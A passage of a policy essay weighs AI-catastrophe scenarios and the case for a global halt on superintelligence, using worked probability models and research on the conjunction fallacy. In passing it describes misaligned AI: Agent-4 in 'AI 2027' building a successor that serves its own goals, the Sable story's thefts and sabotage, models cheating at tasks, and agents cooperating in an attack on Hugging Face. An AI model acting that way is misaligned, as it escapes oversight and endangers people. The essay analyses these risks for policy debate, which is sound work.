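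Hendrycks and colleagues are not optimistic about controlling superintelligence. They consider loss of control highly likely if AI systems conduct AI research at full speed without human involvement. They also fear that governments would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. For comparison, they note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

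Someone can therefore share much of MIRI's pessimism about control and still not favour a negotiated halt. The choice also depends on whether governments would keep such an agreement. But the two proposals are more similar than they look. Barnett and Scher describe Threat of Sabotage as a halt that countries bring about through threats instead of cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and joint off switches to make the standoff more stable, but they don't want it to last for decades.

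Hendrycks and colleagues also include scenarios in which control succeeds. Their diagram of a US project to build superintelligence branches on whether China sabotages it, which country gets ahead, and whether the leader keeps control of its AI. Humanity dies only if the leader loses control. On the other branches, one country crushes its rival with a new weapon, or tensions escalate. A government might therefore fear the project even if it had no worries about alignment.

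### Two endings that depend on alignment

The outcome in *AI 2027* depends on alignment. In the scenario, a leading American company finds evidence that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and humanity is dead by 2030. In the other, the company slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and returns to an earlier model. It then trains new systems whose reasoning people can read, and these eventually lead to an aligned superintelligence.

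In the second ending of *AI 2027*, humanity survives without a halt. The slowdown is short, the company continues towards superintelligence with the government's help, and the United States stays in the race with China. Most of this resembles what Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, for which they rate the risk of loss of control as High. The two works differ on whether a few months of better alignment research could be enough. *AI 2027* does not prove that it could, and the AI Futures Project calls the technical assumptions behind this ending optimistic. But the scenario describes what would have to go right, so readers can judge whether those steps are plausible.

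Even in the good ending, a small committee ends up controlling the superintelligence and could use it to stay in power permanently. This fits the re-rated table, in which successful alignment lowers the risk of loss of control but not the risk of lock-in.

### Sets that vary something else

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research by AI systems leads to rapid progress, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Policymakers can use them to test a proposal against very different futures.

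In one scenario, Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to revive progress, using five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. If the attempt fails, AI shares crash, but people keep cheap and useful tools and have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a similar model, and outsiders remove that model's protections. Criminals use the altered versions for a wave of automated hacking, and governments eventually ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

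A halt would do little in the first ending, where progress has mostly stopped by itself. In the second, a ban on publishing the most powerful models might have been enough if governments had passed it earlier. Neither ending depends on whether a superintelligence is aligned, because nobody builds one. Another scenario, Big AI, is about the concentration of power. A few companies sell capable agents that still need human oversight, and in one ending the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

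The Plateau scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026, already looks less likely because agents can now automate hours of programming. The set is still useful without it because the other scenarios make different assumptions about progress. The Centre for Future Generations takes loss of control seriously and warns that current oversight methods may fail as models become more capable, but it doesn't base all five scenarios on that failure.

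In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, starts from a bad outcome and asks what could have caused it. His five families of causes are misalignment, catastrophic misuse, a few people seizing power or wealth, a shift in world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up. If things do go badly, he guesses that the hot mess will be the cause.

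Barak warns that a remedy for one AI risk can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse, but it would also help those groups dominate everyone else. He worries especially about concentrated power and wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He would probably give more weight than Barnett and Scher do to the Mid rating for lock-in under a halt.

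On misalignment, Barak shares Scott Alexander's objection to the sudden jump in the Sable story and finds *AI 2027* much more realistic. He thinks that scenario is still possible but has become less likely. He argues that today's models fail in ways connected to the task they were given. They cheat at it or pursue it too eagerly, but they rarely pretend to do it while secretly working towards something else. He concludes that one AI can still monitor another without the two conspiring.

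The attack on Hugging Face fits the first part of this well, since the agents were trying to pass their test. Their cooperation is harder to reconcile with his confidence about monitoring, although they all had the same kind of task and a monitor would have a different one.

Barak expects misalignment to either shrink or grow, rather than stay exactly level, as AI systems help build their successors. If each generation had 10% less misalignment than the one before, about 35% of the original amount would remain after ten generations, whereas 10% more each time would raise it to about 2.6 times the original. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort and investment and without new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen. A halt would prevent a disaster if misalignment is growing and mostly postpone the benefits of AI if it is shrinking, so researchers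 would need to measure the trend to know which effect a halt would have.

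## What a scenario that assumes failure can and cannot show

It can be sensible to assume that alignment will fail, as a fixed-premise scenario does. Dam engineers map which villages would flood if a dam burst, and nobody reads the map as a prediction that it will.

A flood map for a dam failure shows which villages would flood if the dam burst. Similarly, a good scenario that assumes alignment fails can support a claim about what would follow, such as that companies would lose control within a few years, or that only a halt would prevent this. It can't support the claim that alignment will fail. The conditional claim is equally true whether the chance of failure is 2% or 98%, so someone who expects alignment to work can accept it without changing their mind.

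The claim "if alignment fails, only a halt saves us" does not by itself show that governments should halt. That also depends on how likely failure is and what a halt would do to a world in which alignment would have worked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the first part of their book that failure is nearly certain. The story of Sable, in the second part, assumes that conclusion, so it can't add support for it.

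### What a worst-case story is good for

The AI Futures Project, whose own scenario *AI 2027* leaves open whether alignment is solved, has made a strong case for writing policies out as stories. Its October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that anyone who favours an AI policy should try to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which that policy makes the world better. Turner and Kokotajlo think many proposals fail this test.

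One of their examples is legal liability for AI companies. They consider it at the point in *AI 2027* when the leading American company doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it risks losing control, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. A law that makes companies pay for harm helps with neither problem, though it might have prevented some risky products earlier. Liability may still be a good idea for other reasons, but we can't rely on it to prevent this particular disaster.

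"Beat China" also does badly as a plan. The essay quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, who asks what the winner would do with a year's lead. People who talk about winning rarely say whether the winner would hack the Chinese projects, lobby the United Nations to ban them, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

Writing a plan out also shows what it requires and which of its steps conflict. While drafting its next scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. The group then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. The group says this also changed its real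 policy priorities. The finding is useful however likely alignment is to fail, because a government that might one day want a pause needs the technology beforehand.

Turner and Kokotajlo recommend that scenario writers ask at each step whether every country and company is already doing what best serves its interests. A country that signs an agreement to stop may keep looking for ways to break it, and if it doesn't in the scenario, the writer has to explain why. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim. Turner and Kokotajlo allow exceptions but want the writer to give a reason for each.

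Other people can check a plan once it is written down. Plan A, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that China would not find one worthwhile. A reader replied in the comments that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed. The objection isn't decisive, but nobody could have raised it against a call for a treaty that gave no details.

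Assuming that alignment fails makes the test stricter. It rules out any plan that depends on an obedient superintelligence, and governments can learn from the remaining plans what they would need to prepare. But passing the test does not make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to a construction firm's bid. A client can reasonably insist on a blueprint and a breakdown of costs, but wouldn't award the contract just because the firm supplied them.

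### The missing half of the comparison

Let *m* be the probability that a superintelligence built on the present course would be misaligned. For any policy,

P(catastrophe | policy) = m · P(catastrophe | misaligned, policy) + (1 − m) · P(catastrophe | aligned, policy).

The vertical bar means "given". "Misaligned" and "aligned" describe what would happen on the present course, so *m* is the same for every policy, even one under which nobody builds a superintelligence for decades. Catastrophe here includes more than loss of control, because someone could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to win a terrible war or set up a permanent dictatorship.

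Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing leads to catastrophe with probability 0.95 if alignment fails and 0.05 if it works. An attempt at a halt leads to catastrophe with probability 0.40 if alignment would have failed, because the attempt may not succeed. If alignment would have worked, the probability is 0.15, because enforcing a halt could itself cause a war or a tyranny. The totals are

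continuing: 0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.05 + 0.90m

halt attempt: 0.40m + 0.15(1 − m) = 0.15 + 0.25m.

These are equal when 0.65m = 0.10, so the break-even probability is about 0.15. Continuing is safer if *m* is lower than that, and the halt is safer if it is higher.

Now suppose the halt is weaker. Several countries cheat, and suspicions about hidden data centres cause repeated military crises. The attempt now carries a risk of 0.85 if alignment would have failed and 0.30 if it would have worked. The break-even probability rises to about 0.71.

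Both results come from the same calculation:

break-even m = (risk added if alignment would have worked) / (risk added if alignment would have worked + risk removed if it would have failed).

For the strong halt this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55), and for the weak one it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10).

| Probability of misalignment (m) | Continuing | Strong halt | Weak halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
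| 30% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 46.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 37.5% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% |

A fixed-premise story covers only the bottom row. In that row, both halts are better than continuing, but so is any halt that reduces the danger at all, however much harm it would do if alignment would have worked. At best, the story offers rough support for the 0.95 and for the 0.40 or 0.85, since one course of events can't establish a probability. It offers no evidence about the 0.05, the 0.15 or the 0.30. Barnett and Scher's risk table also assumes that alignment is hard, but it at least has separate ratings for war and lock-in.

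The missing figures matter most to people with moderate views. Bentham's Bulldog's estimates imply an *m* of 0.09, so with these numbers he would reject both halts, while MIRI's leaders, at roughly 0.9 or more, would choose even the weak one. Someone at 0.30, near the top of the range that Scott Alexander attributes to most people in AI safety, should want the strong halt but reject the weak one. Whether the strong or the weak halt is available depends on further premises about enforcement and government behavior.

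The formula also ignores losses short of catastrophe, such as the lives lost if a halt delays medical cures. Someone who thought such a delay as bad as a further 0.05 chance of catastrophe could add that to the 0.15, which would raise the strong halt's break-even probability to about 0.21. Nothing needs to be added for the case where the superintelligence is misaligned, because it would not deliver the cures.

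The premise is most misleading about alignment research. In the formula, successful research lowers *m*, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the risk of continuing from 50% to 41%. But an author who sets *m* at 1 has assumed that the research failed, so it will look futile in the story whether or not it is futile in reality. Readers therefore can't conclude from Sable that money for alignment research is wasted, because the story assumes that the research fails.

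### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A careful reader could accept the conditional statement without changing their estimate of *m*. This is harder than it sounds, because a detailed story tends to make its events feel more likely.

An event together with a particular cause cannot be more probable than the event alone, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge otherwise. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the others about an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood alone and 3.1% for the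 earthquake and flood, although every such Californian flood is also a North American one.

Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

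Yudkowsky himself discusses this experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*. He concludes that adding detail can make an event seem more plausible even though it necessarily makes the event less probable. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

The effect is larger when the details explain one another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. Similarly, students ranked the possibility that a suspect had killed an employee as more likely when the description added a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. The Sable story is largely made up of such links, since each theft or act of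 sabotage has a motive and leads to the next.

Suppose that a plot has ten steps, and that each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

even though no single step looks doubtful. People rarely do this multiplication, even when it is part of their job. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, gave 215 physicians cases in which an outcome required two things to happen. A lung biopsy reveals cancer, for instance, only if the patient has cancer and the biopsy detects it. Of the physicians, 78.1% made the combined outcome at least as probable as one of the two steps, and only one gave exactly the product of their own two figures. Arkes and colleagues also had one group of obstetricians estimate the steps first, which ought to have helped. In that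 group 70.3% still made the mistake, against 74.6% of those who estimated the whole outcome first, a difference small enough to be chance. An author who sets out every step of a scenario may therefore not protect readers from overrating the sequence.

The size of the effect varies widely with how researchers ask the question and whom they ask. In the best-known version, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a similar version. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites an error rate of 70% from earlier research in which people rated each likelihood from 0 to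 100. The rate was 22% when people instead estimated how many out of 100 individuals would fit each description.

Rewarding correct answers reduces the conjunction fallacy only a little. In *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis with 3,276 participants, the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high when people had an incentive. Discussion seems to help more. According to *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, errors fell dramatically when people could consult each other, particularly in groups of three. Officials who discuss a scenario together and count cases are probably less vulnerable to the fallacy than someone reading it alone.

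Imagining an event can have a similar effect without any added details. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking them to explain the result as well made no difference. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's record did not differ.

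Imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible, at least if the event arouses emotion. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine encounters that might happen to them within five years, using people, places and objects they knew. On the last day of the study, the students imagined some encounters once and others four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.27 after one round to 2.77 after four for unpleasant encounters, and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. Ratings of neutral encounters hardly changed. The emotional encounters had at first seemed less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition closed the gap. Everyday encounters are very different from human extinction, and a plausibility rating is not a probability, so the result is only suggestive about people who come across the same AI disaster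 in a book, a film and a series of interviews.

A story can also make the event it describes seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (first published in 1985, reprinted in 2012), report that this can happen when people struggle to picture the event. This fits Scott Alexander's complaint about the strange twists in the Sable story. A reader who cannot picture the oceans boiling could finish the book less worried than before.

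None of this proves that disaster stories make readers overestimate risk. The students who gave the flood a probability of 2.2% may have forgotten about earthquakes, in which case the longer description would have corrected an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but consider them highly misleading as the main way to judge probability. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending, which is more probable than Sable's particular route to it, so an improbable plot doesn't refute them. But a reader whose estimate has risen can't tell whether it rose because the story reminded them of a real danger or only because the story was coherent.

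The same weakness can make a halt look too easy. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a plan built from likely steps look too likely to succeed, because they underplay the many ways it could fail, each of which seems unlikely. A story in which governments sign a treaty, count chips, inspect data centres and halt AI development in time describes a plan of this kind.

### Assuming the worst on purpose

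Defenders of scenarios that assume alignment fails can fairly claim to be doing what regulators and military planners do. A regulator can test whether a bank would survive a severe recession without forecasting one, and a general can prepare for the enemy's strongest counterattack without claiming to know that it will come. Both assume the worst because an institution that can survive it will probably survive milder trouble. The AI Futures Project uses the military comparison to argue for detailed plans in general. A plan that states which army group will land where, which city it should take by what date and where it will dig in is much easier to criticise than a plan to land everyone and drive for the capital.

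Defenders of these scenarios can also argue that vividness is useful. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* distinguishes a future's probability from its plausibility, which includes how readily people can tell it as a story and treat it as something to act on. An official who reads that the risk is 10% may not know what to do next, but a sequence of events offers places to intervene.

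The defence works well for preparations that cost little if alignment turns out to succeed. Take the off-switch that MIRI asks for as a lesser request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building one lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.80 if alignment fails, and raises it from 0.05 to 0.06 if alignment works, since a government might abuse the power to shut down other people's computers. The break-even probability is

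0.01 / (0.01 + 0.15) ≈ 0.06.

On these figures, even Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 0.09, should want the off-switch. Almost everyone in this debate could plan for the off-switch by assuming the worst case, without first agreeing on how likely that case is.

Assuming that alignment fails is sound practice for someone planning what to do if it does, but it settles most of the question in advance for someone deciding whether to stop building AI at all. Much of the loss from a halt would fall in the world where alignment is solved in time, which the scenario leaves out. Bank regulators face a milder version of this problem. Money that a bank keeps in reserve against a crash can't be lent in ordinary years, so regulators have to decide how severe a recession is worth preparing for, and they don't close every bank that would fail in the worst one imaginable.

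Planners who want to keep that question open can vary the premise. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, treats the difficulty of alignment as one of several unknowns. One of its examples combines three levels of difficulty (easy, moderately hard or very hard) with three arrival times for AGI (in about five years, in about twenty, or not in the foreseeable future) to give nine futures. An ideal policy would work in all of them, but if a policy works in only some, planners have to judge which futures are likelier. The combinations matter too, because people who would want AGI to come late if alignment is hard might want it sooner if alignment is easy.

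The British government's science office, GO-Science, uses a similar method in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which presents five futures meant to help officials test their assumptions. It built the futures by combining six uncertainties in different ways, and left out any policy response by the British government so that officials could try their own policies in each.

The AI Futures Project admits that writing a single scenario has drawbacks. The authors have to pick one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't see which parts the authors are sure of. Having worked out one future in detail, the authors may also start to overrate it. The project's remedy is several scenarios with different starting conditions. For advocates of a halt, the most useful addition would be a story in which alignment would have worked and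 governments halt anyway. Its author would have to describe what people lose by living under the halt, and how anyone finds out that it is safe to end.

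## From the assumption to the case for a halt

### The whole argument

Written out in full, the argument for a worldwide halt has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Any superintelligence that someone builds soon will be misaligned.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, or at least disempower humanity for good.
3. Governments can bring about a worldwide halt and keep it going for long enough.
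4. A halt would do less harm than any alternative.
5. Governments should therefore halt development towards superintelligence.

The assumption that alignment will fail is only the first premise in the case for a halt. The second is about how powerful the system would be and what could stop it, and the third is mostly about politics. The fourth compares outcomes and depends partly on values, such as how to weigh a delayed cure for cancer against a lower chance of extinction. Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion because they don't believe governments would keep their word.

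MIRI's Technical Governance Team has published a version of the argument that needs only a much weaker form of the first premise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they don't fully defend this claim. They think it is enough that success is "far from guaranteed". They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't worry about misalignment could support it too.

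This version is easier to believe, but it relies more heavily on the fourth premise, since at a risk of 10% the break-even calculation can favour continuing. The comparison with nuclear power helps only partly, because a country that rejects a reactor can get electricity from other sources, but there may be no substitute for what an aligned superintelligence could do.

### What each version of the claim recommends

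The claim that alignment won't be solved in time supports a halt that lasts until researchers solve it. The claim that alignment is impossible in principle supports only a permanent halt, since no amount of research would make it safe to resume. The claim that present techniques can't produce an aligned system supports a narrower measure, a ban on those techniques while researchers look for others.

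Anthropic drew a similar distinction in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. In a pessimistic scenario, where AI safety is essentially unsolvable, it said that nobody should develop very advanced AI. In a slightly less pessimistic one, it thought society might need to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. It also said it should act as if either scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

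The permanent halt has a problem that its supporters rarely discuss. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence can't stay safe forever, because even a small yearly risk adds up, but the same is true of a ban. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it is still in force after 20 years is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

and after 100 years it is about 0.13. Anyone who accepts the in-principle claim should therefore expect a ban to fail eventually too, unless governments get better at keeping it. A temporary halt has to last only until the research is done.

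### How much a delay helps

Suppose that solving alignment takes 5 to 30 years and building a superintelligence takes 2 to 15. Suppose also that every length within each range is equally likely and that the two lengths are independent. The numbers are invented, but they are roughly what a moderate pessimist might believe.

Imagine a rectangle with the 25-year range for alignment along one side and the 13-year range for superintelligence along the other. Its area is 25 × 13 = 325. Alignment comes first only if it takes less than 15 years and superintelligence takes longer than that research does. Those cases form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 10 years and an area of 50, so

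P(alignment comes first) = 50 / 325 ≈ 0.15.

If a halt delays superintelligence by 20 years, it arrives in 22 to 35 years. Alignment now comes second only in a smaller triangle, with two sides of 8 years and an area of 32:

P(alignment comes first) = 1 − 32 / 325 ≈ 0.90.

| Delay to superintelligence | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 2 years | 22% |
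| 5 years | 34% |
| 10 years | 54% |
| 20 years | 90% |
| 28 years | 100% |

Each extra year of delay adds three or four percentage points until the delay gets close to 20 years. A short delay therefore helps a little, and only a very long one makes anybody safe. A halt that ended when the solution arrived would last 17.5 years on average, but governments would have to be ready to keep it for 30.

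The table assumes that a delay doesn't change the speed of alignment research. A halt might slow it, because researchers would lose access to the more capable models they would like to study and use as assistants. If research ran at half speed, a 20-year halt would produce only ten years' worth of results, and the chance of success would be 54% instead of 90%. If companies instead delayed superintelligence by two years but tripled the speed of alignment research during that time, the chance would be 38%, which is higher than for a five-year delay with research at its normal speed. Supporters of a halt can reply that much of the work is conceptual or needs only existing models, and that the governments in charge could approve particular experiments.

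### Knowing when to stop

A temporary halt needs a condition for ending it, and nobody has agreed on one. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems. They cite a public statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions don't specify what scientists would have to observe before they agreed. As long as tests on weaker systems can't show how an AI would behave once it could defeat everyone, researchers could find out only by building such a system, which the halt forbids.

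In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities needed to develop AI safely. People must be able to make more capable systems safe, judge how dangerous a given development is, and hold development back when necessary. A halt provides only the third. Ending the halt well requires the other two, and critics of MIRI's plan have most reason to ask about the ability to judge danger.

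Mistakes could also accumulate. If researchers proposed one alignment method a year, none of them worked, and reviewers had a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrong approval over 20 years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation is too simple because real reviewers would learn from earlier proposals, but pressure to end the halt would probably grow over time and might make them less strict.

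The most common reply is that people in ten or twenty years will know far more about alignment, so it would be foolish to write their rules now. They could also raise the limits in small steps and check the results after each, which would make ending a halt much like pacing. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a detailed test, but it requires today's governments to trust some future body with the most dangerous decision in the plan.

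Solving alignment might not be enough to end a halt. Miotti of ControlAI wrote in Persuasion, an online magazine, that even if one brilliant scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. If he is right, governments would have to keep restricting unsafe projects long after the halt ended.

Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to a pause because AI development might resume under worse conditions. During a decade-long halt on training, for example, ordinary chips might become faster and more countries might learn to make them. When training resumed, the first projects could then advance very quickly, with more competitors than there are today. Governments could prevent a sudden jump by lifting the limits slowly, but only if they were still cooperating as they had during the halt.

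### Why not give up

A strong enough belief in the first two premises can lead people to despair instead of supporting a halt. Yudkowsky's April Fool's post of 2022 announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, proposing that people at least help humanity die with a little more dignity. Despite its title, the post argues against giving up. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds always adds the same amount. Moving from odds of 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts as much as moving from even odds to 2 to 1. Someone who expects to lose therefore still has a reason to work on improving the odds.

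Others have used the same assumption to argue against a halt. Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME suggested that solving the safety problem could easily take thirty years. One reply was that nobody could ever stop AI worldwide for that long, so on his own view humanity is doomed anyway and might as well enjoy AI while it can. If a halt is impossible, attempting one would do no harm, but it would not help either.

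The retort is valid only if the chance of a halt is zero, or close enough that the attempt isn't worth making. Suppose someone gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving without a halt and thinks that an attempt at one would succeed, and save everyone, one time in twenty. Trying would raise the chance of survival to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10,

nearly double. That assumes a failed attempt does no harm, and a failed attempt that caused a war would undo the advantage. It also takes the near-certainty of doom for granted. A person who is less sure of it has a lot to lose from recklessness, whether or not a halt is possible.

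Judgements about what is politically possible can change quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but he also dismissed stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, as untenable. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down.

The belief that a halt is impossible can also be self-fulfilling. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who discussed moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, describe many people who would like AGI progress to stop but think that is infeasible. These people ask for something milder so that others will take them seriously. If enough of them do this, each one sees hardly anyone asking for a halt and takes that as proof that it can't be done.

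### Lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case that waiting does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that an aligned superintelligence might cure. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who doesn't pull the trigger is safe. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation, may die during it, and must decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

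His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

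so whenever *x* is below about 97%. At the 90% risk that MIRI's leaders consider a minimum, people would still gain on average, with 140 expected years instead of 40. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the launch would be worthwhile only at a risk below one in three.

This model is an argument against a permanent ban, and few supporters of a halt want one. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. When the initial risk is low, the best choice in these models is usually to launch at once. When it is higher, the best choice is to wait, typically for less than ten years. If safety research is very slow, the best wait is shorter, because people would be dying in the meantime for little benefit. But if the initial risk is extreme and research makes almost no progress,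 which is close to the in-principle claim, the best choice is never to launch.

The invented example shows how much depends on the starting risk. Bostrom's timing model assumes a constant yearly death rate. With 40 years left on average, about 39% of the people alive at the start of a 20-year delay would die during it. If the delay raises the chance of an aligned superintelligence from 15% to 90%, a person's chance of living to see one rises from about 15% to 0.61 × 0.90, or 55%. A halt wins easily, even though nobody but existing people counts. If alignment already had an 80% chance and the delay raised it to 95%, the person's chance would fall from 80% to 58%. (The figure of 39% probably exaggerates the loss. At 170,000 deaths a day, 20 years would bring about 1.2 billion deaths, nearer 15% of today's population.)

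Bostrom deliberately leaves people who don't exist yet out of his calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If future generations count as much as present ones, a delay of a few decades matters very little compared with extinction, which would prevent all of their lives. In the online version, he emphasised that the analysis omits other important factors. A critic predicted in the comments that people would quote the calculation in favour of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse its perspective all things considered. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, does read the paper as a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

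Bostrom would also pause later than MIRI would. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers would then have the actual system to study. MIRI wants to stop well before AGI, because AI that can do AI research might produce something much stronger before anyone could react. They disagree mainly about whether people could still stop once AGI exists.

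### Cheating and lasting power

A halt that left out even one capable country might only change who builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. Delays of that length barely help in the invented example.

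Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence, because a superintelligence could overpower any government. This is true if the first two premises are, but they affect what a government does only if it believes them. A government that considers alignment easy would see a secret project as a way to win, and would have more to gain if everyone else halted. Governments that share the pessimists' view of alignment could therefore maintain a halt with much less policing than governments that signed only under pressure. The next section covers the inspections and chip controls meant to catch cheating.

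Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, though they think continuing as now creates more. Under their plan, the United States and China would run the Executive Council and could add other members. The plan lets a small number of parties change the rules so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But this would also let a very small number of governments keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, or end it to suit themselves.

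One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* complained that the post left readers with two bad choices, an infeasible pause and a sudden totalitarian world government. The commenter wanted governments to start with smaller steps, such as monitoring computing power and making clear that existing laws apply to AI. Miotti also rejects a global regulator. In his plan, a coalition of strong countries bans superintelligence at home and prevents anyone else from building it. This avoids creating a world authority, but the effect on countries outside the coalition might be much the same.

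The risk of entrenched power is one of the best reasons to make a halt temporary and to specify who can end it. It is a weaker reason to continue AI development without a halt, because a company or country that controlled an obedient superintelligence would have far more power than an agency that inspects computer chips.

### Prohibition or pacing

By the end of 2026, several leading AI companies had accepted that development might be going too fast. The main public dispute had shifted from whether to worry about superintelligence to whether slowing development would be enough.

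In the Persuasion article in June, Miotti had argued for prohibition on the grounds that AI capabilities are growing much faster than researchers' ability to understand and control them, and that there is "no technical solution in sight". He also thought a ban was urgent. Building superintelligence currently takes enormous data centres and chips from a few companies, so a ban can be monitored, but within a few years the necessary resources might become small enough to hide.

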